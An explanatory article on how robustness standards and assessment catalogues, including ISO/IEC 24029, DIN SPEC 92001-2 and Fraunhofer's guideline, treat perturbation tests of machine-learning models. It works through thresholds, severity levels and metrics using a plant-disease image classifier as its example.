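# What AI robustness standards and assessment catalogues require of perturbation testing

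## Perturbation tests and the kinds of document that ask for them

A perturbation test measures how much worse a machine-learning model performs when something disturbs its inputs. The tester takes data on which the model's performance is known, changes them in a defined way (for example, blurs photographs, adds background noise to recordings or puts typing errors into text), runs the model again and compares the results. A model that keeps its performance under such changes is robust to them. Developers care about robustness because inputs in daily use are often worse than those in a test set. Cameras shake, lenses collect dirt, and people sometimes tamper with inputs.

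Several bodies have published documents on how to run perturbation tests or how to judge them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint series on neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. The German standards institute, DIN, has DIN SPEC 92001-2. The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and Fraunhofer, a network of applied-research institutes, have catalogues of criteria, and the car industry has its own safety guidance. The choice of disturbances and pass mark strongly affects the result, so it matters who makes that choice under each document, what that person must write down, and what limits the choice.

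### One classifier under blur

*AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) describes a small neural network meant for farmers' phones in Bangladesh. It sorts photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants into 12 classes, healthy or diseased. It classifies 99.57% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Under blur, accuracy stays above 90% through the fourth of five steps, then falls to 64.06% at the fifth.

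Blur is here the *perturbation family*, one kind of disturbance, and the five steps are its *severity levels*. Research papers often say "corruption type" for the family; in the words of *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), the type specifies "the mechanism of degradation" and the level controls its strength. Accuracy is the *metric*. The *performance drop* is performance on unperturbed inputs minus performance on perturbed ones, so at level 5 it comes to 35.51 percentage points. The *threshold*, τ, is the largest drop with which the system still passes. Put together, a system passes if

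M(clean) − M(f, s) ≤ τ  for every f in F and every s in S

where M is the metric, F the set of families the tester chose and S the set of severity levels.

If τ is ten points and S contains levels 1 to 4, the classifier passes because every drop is below 9.6 points. If S also includes level 5, it fails by more than 25 points. If the tester instead averages the drops over the five levels, the mean is 9.18 points and the classifier passes again. If the levels count equally in that mean, the first four drops average only 2.6 points, so most of the 9.18 comes from level 5, where the classifier gets about a third of its answers wrong.

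Testers use this freedom. The five-step scale comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applied 15 families of corruption, from sensor noise to fog, at five levels each to photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. *SwordBench* (2026), an evaluation of methods for steering image models, leaves out level 5 of that benchmark because the damage often hides the object that the model should recognise. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only level 5, following earlier papers. Both choices are defensible, but with a ten-point threshold the plant classifier would pass under one and fail under the other.

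A severity number also means different things for different families of perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, and they correct for this by dividing each model's errors by those of a fixed reference model. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adds six sensor and transmission faults to four families from the existing benchmark. Dust and droplets, for instance, cover 2% of the image at level 1 and 30% at level 5. No published scale existed for these faults, so the paper calibrated its own against measures of image similarity before running any model. Even then, level 5 of the new faults was often harsher than level 5 of the old ones. A claim such as "robust up to severity 3" is therefore of very little use to a buyer unless someone has tied level 3 to a physical quantity or to conditions in the field.

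The choice of metric also affects how models compare. The reference model in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark is AlexNet, an early image classifier that got 43.5% of clean ImageNet pictures wrong. The later ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong, and its errors on corrupted pictures were about 77% of AlexNet's, averaged over the corruption families. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets in how far performance falls from each model's own clean level. A rule that considers only this drop can rate two models equally when one is right far more often in fog, and it can even favour a model that performed poorly on clean pictures. A drop threshold therefore needs a minimum for clean performance beside it. The primer by Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, also gives a ratio, perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is 0.64 for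 the plant classifier at level 5. A threshold for a ratio is a different number from a threshold for a difference, so a document that asks for "a threshold" without specifying the metric leaves both the metric and the number open.

How large τ may be depends on the use. Ben Braiek and Khomh observe that a model supporting clinical decisions must stay within a much tighter tolerance than a spam filter. They therefore define a model as robust if variations within a specified domain of changes do not push its performance below the permitted level. A claim of robustness can be tested only if both the changes and the permitted level are specified.

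The tester also chooses the test data. Mandal and colleagues photographed their plants with consumer smartphones, in two districts, over a winter season. Blurring photographs from a different phone or season might give a different result. The tester therefore has to define the *domain of use*, the range of inputs and conditions for which a system is intended, before choosing the perturbations. A verdict of "robust" depends on the data, F, S, M, τ and how the tester combines the results, so changing any of these can change the verdict even if the model stays the same.

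### Accidents, attacks and individual failures

Blur from a shaky hand is an accident. *Corruption robustness* means keeping performance under naturally occurring disturbances of this sort. *Adversarial robustness* means keeping it under perturbations that someone has optimised to cause errors, often so small that a person would not notice them. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the difference as that between an average and a minimum. For a classifier g, an input x with the correct answer y, a corruption c and an added change δ no larger than a budget b:

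corruption robustness = average over c of P( g(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P( g(x + δ) = y )

The average weights corruptions roughly by how often they occur in the world, while the minimum ignores frequency because an attacker needs only one change that works. The pass rule above is somewhere between the two because it takes the worst result over the chosen families and levels, but nobody chose those families to target this particular model.

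In an adversarial test, the attack method replaces the family, and the budget b replaces the severity level. This gives the tester another way to make the test too easy, because a weak attack may find no errors where a stronger one would find many. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) noted that new attacks often quickly defeated new defences, so passing a test against last year's attack gives weaker assurance than passing one against fog, which does not adapt. A good score on one kind of test cannot substitute for a good score on the other, and DIN SPEC 92001-2 (DIN, 2020) has a separate set of clauses for each.

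Testers can also count individual failures instead of comparing two totals. For example, a model might classify 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly both before and after blurring, even though 30 answers changed from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The performance drop is zero, but the model changed its answer on at least 60 photographs. If the test requires unchanged answers, the *failure rate* is at least 6%.

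A failure rate of this kind can be measured without knowing the correct answers. To test a text classifier against typing errors, the tester swaps neighbouring letters and checks whether the output changes, without labelling the texts first. But a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the change counts as stable. The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) provides for both measures, each with its own threshold. A five per cent limit on the drop is a different requirement from a five per cent limit on failures.

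### What each type of document can demand

According to Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (2021), which governs how ISO and IEC documents are drafted, a document such as a standard imposes no obligation by itself, but a law or contract that refers to it can.

How much a document demands of those who follow it depends on its verbs. "Shall" marks a requirement, which they must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which leaves other options open. "May" gives permission, and "can" only states that something is possible. *Normative* parts of a document contain such provisions, while *informative* parts explain, give background or offer examples. A list of perturbations in an informative annex therefore suggests tests but doesn't require them, however thorough the list is.

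Two rules in the same directives affect perturbation tests. The first is that requirements must be objectively verifiable, and drafters may not use phrases such as "sufficiently strong". This rules out "the system shall be sufficiently robust" but permits "the provider shall set a threshold before the test", which an outsider can verify even though the provider chooses the number. The second rule allows a document to leave characteristics to the supplier, provided the supplier states what it chose. For complex products, ISO and IEC prefer a list of performance data to exhaustive performance requirements, but they do not accept that approach for health and safety requirements. A robustness threshold for a pedestrian detector is probably a safety requirement, though this is open to argument.

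A *technical report* is the weakest type in this respect. It collects information, for example on the state of the art. Under the directives it may not contain requirements, recommendations or even permissions, so nobody can conform to it or violate it. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 and its European adoption, CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023), are both technical reports. The European version's annex on data perturbation is labelled "informative".

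An *International Standard* is based on consensus and formally approved, and it can contain requirements. ISO/IEC (2023) published one in the same series, ISO/IEC 24029-2, on formal methods, which use mathematical proof where a perturbation test uses samples. A *draft International Standard* can also state requirements, but they are provisional. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 opens with a warning that it is not an International Standard and may change without notice, so a provider who builds a test on it before the final standard is published risks the text changing. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue. For Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC (2022) set the end of voting at 4 October 2022, and the finished standard followed about ten months later.

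ISO and IEC issue a *publicly available specification* (PAS) to meet an urgent market need. A PAS requires only the consensus of the experts in a working group or of an outside organisation, and competing specifications may cover the same subject. ISO keeps a PAS for at most six years, then converts it into an International Standard or withdraws it.

DIN uses the same abbreviation for its own fast procedure, which produces a *DIN SPEC*. Under the rules of DIN (2024), three organisations can form a consortium, and they need not represent different interests. They decide by simple majority and need not publish a draft for comment. DIN advertises the format as a marketing instrument. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, objects to its use for workplace safety, which KAN (2024) believes belongs with committees that follow the full rules on membership, participation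 and approval. Each edition of a DIN SPEC lasts at most six years. DIN lists the December 2020 edition of DIN SPEC 92001-2 as current, but that edition cannot continue unchanged beyond December 2026.

A document prepared with more care can therefore be worded less strictly. A technical report has to pass through the full committee procedure but is not allowed to set requirements, whereas a DIN SPEC can come from three like-minded companies and still contain whole clauses of them.

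*Criteria catalogues* from a government office or a research institute are outside this system. Their publishers do not need consensus among national committees and do not have to use "shall" as the directives define it. Public buyers give weight to BSI's catalogues because BSI is a federal authority, but a criterion binds a provider only if a law, contract, tender or certification scheme makes it binding. The same is true of a Fraunhofer catalogue, which has scientific reputation but no public authority.

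Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in KAN's newsletter, warn that judges and contractual partners may assume a company knew about even non-binding content and had to observe it. A provider that ignored every recommendation on perturbation testing might therefore have to explain why after an accident.

DIN SPECs are free to download, but ISO and the national institutes sell their texts. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 costs 67 Swiss francs. Only a preview of Part 1 is free. Its table of contents lists the annex on perturbation as informative, but the preview doesn't show what the annex recommends.

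### Who designs the test and who judges it

The *provider* is the organisation that builds or supplies the system. It usually designs the perturbation test too, because it knows the model, holds the data and has to run tests during development anyway. The *assessor* is the person who judges whether the system meets the requirements, and may work for the provider, a customer or an independent body.

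How much an assessor can do depends on what the document requires. If the provider must set τ before the test and justify it, the assessor can check dated records to see whether it did. The assessor can also rerun the blur test to check the accuracy the provider reported at level 4. To judge whether level 4 was the right place to stop, the assessor needs to know how blurred farmers' photographs are and how much harm a wrong diagnosis does, and needs the authority to reject a test that the provider carried out exactly as planned.

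## ISO/IEC 24029: from describing methods to requiring justified choices

The ISO/IEC series on neural networks lets the provider choose the blur levels and nearly everything else in a perturbation test. Part 1, published in March 2021, describes methods and sets no requirements. Under the draft of Part 3, dated 8 December 2025, a provider that wanted to claim conformity would have to document and justify its choices.

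### Part 1: the goals depend on the case

ISO/IEC (2021) define robustness as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No system meets that definition literally, because enough blur makes any photograph unrecognisable. Someone therefore has to decide how robust a system needs to be, and against what. ISO/IEC leave that decision to each case because "certain organizations or situations require different robustness goals and metrics". Part 1 is a technical report, so it could not have set requirements anyway, but ISO/IEC's reason for leaving the decision open would apply just as well to a full standard.

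The goals must be precise. ISO/IEC consider it too vague, for example, to ask only that a network cope with inputs unlike its training data, because the same network could comply fully or not at all depending on which inputs the tester picks.

The report then describes a typical workflow in six steps:

1. State the robustness goals. The provider names what it will test, the metrics, and the criteria for the final decision. It can ask stakeholders to approve these criteria.
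2. Plan the tests. The provider writes a testing protocol with the rationale, design, methodology, proposed analysis and record-keeping. For details of what belongs in one, ISO/IEC point to the standard for clinical investigations of medical devices.
3. Conduct the tests in the real world, in simulation, or both.
4. Analyse the outcomes with the metrics from step 1.
5. Interpret the analysis.
6. Decide whether the system met the test objectives. If it didn't, return to whichever earlier step needs repair.

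The comparison with clinical studies works well until step 6, where the examples of repair are adding goals, modifying or adding metrics, considering other aspects and re-planning the tests. A drug company that changed the main outcome of a trial after seeing the results would raise suspicion. But the workflow allows a provider whose classifier fails under blur either to train it on more blurred photographs or to switch to a less strict metric. Sometimes the first metric was a poor choice, but the six steps don't distinguish that case from one where the provider changed the metric only because it disliked the result.

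Providers have many metrics to choose from, and the choice can determine whether a model passes. The contents list of ISO/IEC (2021) includes about ten measures for classifiers, among them balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 leaf photographs correctly, 950 of healthy leaves and 50 of diseased ones. After blurring, it misses half the diseased leaves and makes no other mistakes. Accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 25, so if the maximum allowed drop is ten points, the model passes on accuracy and fails on balanced accuracy. ISO/IEC warn that an inappropriate metric can mislead, but the provider decides which metric is appropriate.

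Perturbation tests belong to what ISO/IEC call statistical methods, which measure performance on specified datasets and give reproducible results. Formal methods prove a property over a whole domain. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement. According to ISO/IEC, each type of method covers only part of robustness, and testers usually need to combine statistical and empirical methods.

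ISO/IEC list four criteria for a statistical assessment:

- **Test data.** They span the inputs and conditions of interest for the application, and can be real or simulated.
- **Model setting.** A version with rounded weights, made to fit on a phone, may behave differently from the original.
- **Metrics.** The tester chooses one or more that suit the task and the data.
- **Decision method.** A statistical test determines whether the model is robust enough for the stated goal.

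The data are the hard part, because ISO/IEC know of no general method for assessing whether a dataset is relevant. They say this "often relies on human judgment". Some techniques, such as examining how a network represents the data internally, can support that judgement but not replace it. Two competent engineers could therefore disagree about whether a winter's photographs from two districts represent what farmers will upload, and Part 1 gives an assessor no rule for settling the disagreement. The statistical test at the end can show that a drop of eight points on these data is unlikely to be chance, but not that these were the right data. ISO/IEC also warn that testers are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee anything about a system's performance.

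### The examples in Annex A

Annex A, an informative annex on data perturbation, is the closest the report comes to a list of tests. According to the headings in ISO/IEC's contents list, it has seven example perturbations for images: homogeneous noising, brightening, vibration and rotation, atmospheric turbulence, blurring, blooming and smear. Atmospheric turbulence is the shimmer that warm air causes over long distances. Blooming happens when an overexposed spot on a camera chip spills electric charge into its neighbours, and smear is a bright streak running through a strong light source. Both are typical of CCDs, an older kind of camera chip. For sound, the annex has two groups of attacks, one in the audible range and one using ultrasound.

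The selection is odd because the image perturbations are mostly accidental effects of optics and sensors, whereas the sound perturbations are attacks. There is no heading for background noise in speech recognition, or for text or tabular data. Fog, rain and dirty lenses are also missing, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark had included fog two years earlier. The headings label the perturbations as examples, and a provider would be unwise to treat them as a minimum set.

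The free preview doesn't show whether the annex gives parameters or severity levels. ISO/IEC's catalogue lists the full 31-page report at 159 Swiss francs.

In the bibliography of the Russian adoption, *ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022/ISO/IEC TR 24029-1-2021* (2022), a run of entries deals with camera shake, turbulence, blur and CCD sensors, in the same order as the headings of Annex A. The two entries just before them are about measuring the size of a change. One is Levenshtein's 1965 paper, the origin of the edit distance that counts inserted, deleted or replaced characters, and the other is a 2004 paper on structural similarity between images. The annex therefore probably discusses how to measure a perturbation and draws on physical models of cameras. A tester can use such a model to simulate turbulence of a given strength, but must still choose the right strength for a particular product. Even if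 the annex recommended one, a provider could ignore it.

### How Part 2 bounds a perturbation

Part 2, the 2023 standard on formal methods, requires exact limits because a proof has to cover a defined set of inputs. Clearly defined attributes must determine the domain, and these attributes "should be bounded in the robustness specification". In one example, a network has correctly recognised a car, and the property to prove is that it still classifies the picture as a car for every rotation within 5 degrees. A perturbation test would try some of these angles, while a proof covers all of them, though only for that one picture. According to ISO/IEC, the method can return a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The provider can also ask how far the picture can turn before the classification changes, which gives a measured limit that a buyer can compare with how the camera will be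 mounted. The 5 degrees are only an illustration, because Part 2 requires the provider to state a precise bound but doesn't determine how wide it should be.

### The draft of Part 3 and its status

Part 3 covers statistical methods, so it is the part that applies most directly to perturbation tests. ISO/IEC began the project in August 2023 in a working group on trustworthiness and registered the draft on 2 December 2025. The Greek standards body opened the draft to public comment from 2 February to 27 March 2026. The draft has been at stage 40.60 since voting closed in April, and ISO/IEC's catalogue lists it as under development. If the remaining steps take as long as they did for Part 2, the standard will be published around February 2027.

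The draft is only 16 pages long, but it contains dozens of "shalls". For the design of a perturbation test, these are the provisions that matter most:

| Subject | What the draft provides | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The provider must define it before the assessment and justify it | The number |
| Single perturbations | The provider must consider each one separately, whenever possible | Which families to include |
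| Combinations | The provider must also test the meaningful ones | Which ones are meaningful |
| Data | The provider must document and justify the choice of data and how it obtained or altered them | The dataset and the tools |
| Type, variability and intensity of each challenge | The provider should describe them formally and give a justification | The severity levels, and whether to describe them at the start |
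| Adversarial test | The provider can measure errors under a fixed maximum change | The attack and the maximum |

### What the provider must test and write down

ISO/IEC's draft requires the provider to identify, document and evaluate the risks to robustness. The provider must specify its robustness objectives and metrics at the start of the project. It must also document the domain of use and the criteria for the unusual conditions it considers.

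Testing perturbations separately shows which one causes the damage. If a model loses 12 points on photographs that are both dark and blurred, the developers don't know whether to work on the darkness or the blur. But a model can also handle each alone and fail on the two together, so the draft requires tests of combinations as well. Testing every combination would be a lot of work. The seven image perturbations of Annex A, at five severity levels each, require 35 single tests. They form 21 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, which adds 525 tests, not counting combinations of three or more.

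So the draft has to restrict the duty, and it does so with the word "meaningful", which it doesn't define. For a car's camera, rain at night with oncoming headlights is obviously a meaningful combination, but heat shimmer with rotation is less clear. An assessor can check that the provider tested some combinations, but whether it left out a meaningful one would be a matter of opinion. This is a problem because the directives require a standard's requirements to be objectively verifiable. The same problem affects "whenever possible", which limits the duty to test separately, and "as much as possible", which limits the duty to cover the domain of use.

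The provider may also divide the domain into regions, such as day and night. It must then justify the division and evaluate each region against that region's threshold, so that a good daytime result cannot hide a bad night-time one. However, the draft does not require a provider to explain why it left the domain undivided, so a provider with a weak night-time result could report a single drop for all hours.

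The provider must give reasons for the design of its datasets and describe its selection criteria and any tool or algorithm that selects, generates or transforms data, such as a program that adds artificial blur. If the provider uses real photographs instead, it may need two separate sets, one taken in normal conditions and one in abnormal conditions, and the main difference between them must be the condition under test. Matching the sets in other respects can be difficult. For example, clear photographs from July and foggy ones from November also differ in daylight and foliage, so the measured drop in performance would mix the effect of fog with the effect of the season.

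These duties partly make up for the weakest provision in the draft, which says only that providers "should" describe each challenge's type, variability and intensity, even though a threshold means little without that description. An assessor who has the blurring program's settings can at least work out how strong the blur was. But a description written at the start of the project, before there were any results, would show what the provider expected its users to encounter. The data documentation shows what the provider ended up testing, and the reasons it gives may concern the needs of the test method more than conditions in the field.

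After release, the provider must regularly collect data representative of actual use and test the model against the same thresholds as before, at intervals that depend on the risk. If a model keeps learning in operation, the provider must assess it on both the old and the new data distribution. Continued testing matters for a model like the plant classifier, whose users will replace their phones. But because the thresholds stay the same, a lax one, once accepted, also applies to later checks.

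### Where the list of perturbations comes from

ISO/IEC's draft describes two ways of finding perturbations. In the *top-down* process, the provider breaks the intended domain into parts and derives perturbations from each. For a self-driving car, the parts might be weather, lighting and road conditions, and the perturbations might include rain and low sun. In the *bottom-up* process, the provider collects data on failures in the field and looks for kinds of disturbance that nobody had thought of.

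The draft recommends the top-down process at the start of a project, when there are usually no field data to learn from. This process can identify only the problems that its participants think of. The bottom-up process can reveal others, but only if somebody noticed and reported the failures. For example, a farmer who sprays a healthy crop because of a wrong diagnosis may never learn that the diagnosis was wrong. A provider would benefit from using both processes, though the draft doesn't clearly require it.

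The draft also assigns its measuring methods rather loosely to these two processes. It places performance drops and failure rates under the top-down process, and three more mathematical methods, none of which starts from field data, under the bottom-up process.

Before testing, the provider also has to state whether it is assessing robustness inside or outside the intended domain. ISO/IEC's example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background speech and a cheap microphone are unusual conditions within its domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Data can also fall outside the domain because their proportions differ from those intended. If the intended users are half men and half women, average performance may be different for a group that is 80% men, even though every voice is of a familiar kind.

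A provider can use this boundary to its advantage by declaring very blurred photographs, like those at level 5 in the plant classifier's test, outside the domain of use and leaving them out of the in-domain assessment. It would have to document the narrower domain, so a careful buyer could learn that the app isn't meant for such photographs. But the buyer would have to see that documentation, and farmers would still take blurred photographs as often as before.

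### Three rules for passing

For three kinds of measurement, ISO/IEC's draft contains a rule that turns a number into a verdict:

performance drop: M(normal) − M(disturbed) < τ

failure rate: failed test cases / all test cases < φ

violation probability: P(the model violates the robustness property) < p*

Before the assessment, the provider must set τ, φ and p* based on the task, domain, use case and its context, and on existing knowledge and good practice. If the measured value is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust along that property".

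This last "shall" means that once the provider has set an acceptable threshold and the system has met it, an assessor who applies the draft can't withhold the verdict because the system seems fragile. The assessor can object only to the threshold, the data or the perturbations. The words "along that property" partly offset this by limiting the verdict to the property tested. A model that passes under blur counts as robust only to that blur in that domain, so a sales brochure that calls it "robust according to ISO/IEC" would be wrong.

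The rules for drops and failure rates also don't allow for sampling error. If 4 of 100 test cases fail, the system passes a 5% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1% to 10%. With 400 failures in 10,000 cases, it would run from 3.6% to 4.4%. Part 1 at least mentions a statistical test for reaching the decision. The draft of Part 3 discusses confidence intervals among its examples but doesn't require the upper end of the interval to be below the threshold, so a provider could object if a stricter assessor asked for that.

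Violation probability, unlike the other two, is tested with random changes instead of a list of known perturbations. A program generates these changes around an input and estimates how often they make the model break the required property, such as keeping its answer the same. If the permitted probability is one in a million, plain random sampling needs about three million trials without a single violation to support the claim with 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ only falls to 0.05 when n is about three million. The draft therefore mentions *multi-level splitting*, in which the program first finds changes that bring the model nearer to an error, then searches further from those, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million, and each stage needs far fewer trials.

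The result still depends on the range of random changes. Suppose a model fails whenever a picture is rotated by more than 10 degrees in either direction. If the tester draws angles uniformly from −5 to +5 degrees, the violation probability is zero. If the range is −20 to +20 degrees, it is one half. A stricter threshold p* does not remove this dependence on the range.

Two more methods in the draft have no pass mark. One estimates the smallest change that could alter a model's decision. The other measures how curved the set of the model's outputs is, on the theory that a simpler shape goes with greater robustness. ISO/IEC recommend using them only to compare models, which seems sensible because few buyers would know what limit to set on curvature.

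### Attacks

The draft classes adversarial robustness as a form of robustness within the domain, but its clause on measuring it has just two sentences. According to ISO/IEC, a tester can count how many inputs the model misclassifies when subjected to "a fixed maximum input perturbation". The clause names several ways to produce the changes, among them the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The fast method takes a single step:

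x′ = x + b · sign(∇ₓ L(g(x), y))

Here g(x) is the model's answer to the input x, y is the correct answer and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the loss, and the method moves every pixel by the full budget b in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and moving any pixel that has changed by more than b back to within that limit.

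With the same budget, the repeated method usually finds more errors than the single step, but the provider may use either. The clause gives no value for b and doesn't specify how to measure the size of a change. The measure matters because a model can resist slight changes to every pixel but not complete changes to a few, or the reverse. The clause uses "can" throughout, so a provider can choose another method without violating it. If attacks are among the risks the provider identified, the general duties to set and justify a threshold still apply, but the draft doesn't require a strong attack.

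### No exhaustive list

ISO/IEC say the draft doesn't prescribe perturbations because an exhaustive list "is not possible". There are too many ways to specify the circumstances in which a system should be robust, and they depend largely on the use case. The draft gives examples instead: power-line noise in heart recordings, weather and lighting in images, accents and background noise in speech, and failing sensors in networks of connected devices.

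This is hard to dispute as a claim about all neural networks. The same standard has to serve heart monitors and translation software, and a fixed list of perturbations would be too long for one provider and useless to another. A list could also do harm if providers trained their models on the listed perturbations and stopped looking for others. But the argument only rules out a complete list, so the standard could still set a short minimum, such as requiring anyone testing a camera-based system to include blur and poor light or explain why they don't apply.

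Without such a minimum, omissions are difficult to challenge. An assessor can object if a risk on the provider's own list has no test. But if the list omits a risk such as fog, the assessor has to know independently that it matters and persuade the provider. The general duty to identify risks and the requirement that datasets suit the use case both help, and may be enough for an experienced assessor in a familiar field. In a new field, there is little existing knowledge to appeal to, and the provider probably knows more than the assessor.

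### Thresholds after a baseline evaluation

Under the draft, the provider would normally set its thresholds at the start of the project. If it hasn't, it can set one during design and development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". This is reasonable. If an agricultural agency needs an app that is right at least 90% of the time, even with blurred photographs, the developers can't say what drop in accuracy is acceptable until they know how well the model does on clear ones. The largest acceptable drop would be 9.57 points for the plant classifier, which scores 99.57% on unaltered photographs, but only 2 points for a model that starts at 92%.

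The draft doesn't restrict the baseline to clear photographs. A provider could blur the photographs during development, find a drop of 35.51 points at level 5 and then set the threshold at 36, which would make the later test a formality. The provider would still have set its threshold "ahead of the assessment", since the formal assessment belongs to the verification and validation stage. Even an honest provider will have run such tests, because developers need to know where their model is weak.

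The provider can also adjust the definition of the domain during development "to better reflect the development of the system". If engineers have learned that users hold the phone further from the leaf than expected, they should update the domain. But a provider could use the same sentence to justify excluding conditions that the model handles badly.

The duty to justify the threshold stands in the way. The provider has to derive a threshold of 36 points from the task and the use case, and can't justify it by saying that its model loses 35.51 points. It would have to argue that farmers are well served by an app that gets more than a third of very blurred photographs wrong. An assessor who reads that argument can reject it, but one who only checks that a justification exists and is dated before the test will let it through. The draft doesn't clearly say which check assessors should make. It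 also doesn't require the provider to disclose the development results it had seen when it chose the threshold. An assessor who wants to know whether the provider fitted the threshold to the model should ask for those results, with their dates.

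## DIN SPEC 92001-2 and the Fraunhofer catalogue: deriving the test from a risk analysis

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires a provider to identify the risks to robustness and to justify its thresholds, but it explains little about how to derive the thresholds from the risks. DIN SPEC 92001-2 and the Fraunhofer catalogue, both several years older, begin with the risk analysis. The provider works out what could disturb the inputs in its own application, how likely that is and how much harm a wrong output would do. It then derives the perturbations, their severity and the pass mark from this analysis rather than from a general list.

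The test is derived from a risk analysis because the same technical task can carry very different risks. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt et al., 2024) compares two systems that recognise people in camera images. One switches on the light at a private front door for people but not for cats or dogs, and the other helps to run regional trains without a driver. If fog makes the first system miss one person in ten, the light stays off for a few visitors. The same failure rate on a railway line could kill someone. The perturbations also differ, since a camera on a moving train vibrates, unlike one above a door. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the EU's AI Act, likewise expects the provider to narrow the robustness goal to the perturbations that its system can face.

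### The two tracks of DIN SPEC 92001-2

DIN SPEC 92001-2 applies to AI modules, which Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, explain as software modules consisting of AI algorithms. About twenty organisations wrote it in 18 months, among them Bosch, Microsoft's German subsidiary, several universities and a TÜV Süd company. DIN's *Robust AI*, a short case study, counts 53 technical requirements, arranged along a process of risk management. After a clause on general goals, the contents list goes through the same five steps twice, first for adversarial and then for corruption robustness:

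1. Scope, context and criteria
2. Threat model analysis
3. Likelihood and impact analysis
4. Robustness evaluation
5. Mitigations

In the first step, the organisation develops general requirements for the risks of its own AI. The second and third steps largely determine what it has to test in the fourth.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model as the assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate its gradient and use the fast gradient sign method. Someone who can only upload photographs to an app has to look for weak spots by trial and error. Someone who sticks a printed pattern on a road sign can change only part of the picture. Each assumption leads to a different attack method and budget.

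DIN also uses the heading "threat model analysis" for corruption, where the provider has to consider what could go wrong without an attacker. Wang and colleagues report that DIN defines corruption robustness broadly, as coping with differences between development data and deployment data. It includes *spatial robustness*, which means coping with shifted or rotated images. Under this definition, sharp photographs from a district where nobody took training pictures would also belong to the corruption track of the plant classifier described earlier. Blurring the existing photographs can't test for that, so the provider would need new ones.

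The analysis of likelihood and impact can remove a whole group of tests. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) gives an example that follows the same reasoning, though it isn't based on DIN SPEC 92001-2. The system detects tracks in camera images, and its risk analysis rated the likelihood of an attacker creating adversarial examples to take control of it as "negligibly small". Instead of evidence that the detector withstands attacks, the safety argument therefore needs only a reasoned case that such evidence is unnecessary, approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and the domain. The detector still has to cope with adverse natural conditions.

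This saves a lot of work, and for many systems it is probably right. But the estimate is hard to check. A provider can look up how many foggy days a region has, but there is no comparable record of attacks on a new kind of system, and such attacks can become more likely as soon as somebody publishes a method. Approval by a team with mixed expertise is a sensible safeguard, though its effectiveness depends on how independent the team is.

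DIN's contents list shows about five pages on likelihood and impact for attacks and three for corruption, while the evaluation clauses, 5.3.4 and 5.4.4, take up about two each. According to the case study, the evaluation is empirical and its steps should take place in digital, simulated or physical environments, or a combination, depending on how the organisation develops and uses the AI. For example, a tester can alter the pixels of stored pictures, render a foggy road in a simulator or drive a car into real fog. The digital test is cheap and repeatable, but may miss effects such as headlights reflecting off the droplets.

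Neither the contents list nor the case study prescribes perturbation families, strengths or metrics for every provider. This suits a series that OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes as aimed at companies across all sectors. Mitigation comes last and changes the model, so a provider has to repeat the evaluation afterwards for its figures to describe the product it sells.

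DIN sorts the 53 requirements into priority categories and suggests that developers and operators sort their modules into risk categories. Part 1 of the series already distinguishes high-risk from low-risk modules, according to a DIN brochure. The case study uses the term "requirements", but also "guidelines and recommendations for action". A buyer who asks for testing "according to DIN SPEC 92001-2" should therefore specify which priority categories the provider has to fulfil and who decides the module's risk category.

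Stephan Hinze, managing director of neurocat, the company that initiated the specification, says in the case study that the specification can make software more resistant to "all conceivable disruptive processes". This is an overstatement, because an evaluation built on a threat model covers only the threats in that model. In July 2024, DIN (2024) published a separate technical specification, DIN/TS 92004, on identifying and analysing the risks of AI systems throughout their life cycle. Providers can use it for the risk analysis on which the robustness tests depend.

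### How the Fraunhofer catalogue gets from risks to tests

The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) published its catalogue in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), as the catalogue is titled in English, is written for both developers and assessors. The institute had already tried the method in pilot assessments with companies. The catalogue has more than 160 pages and covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. Robustness is one of five risk areas in the reliability dimension.

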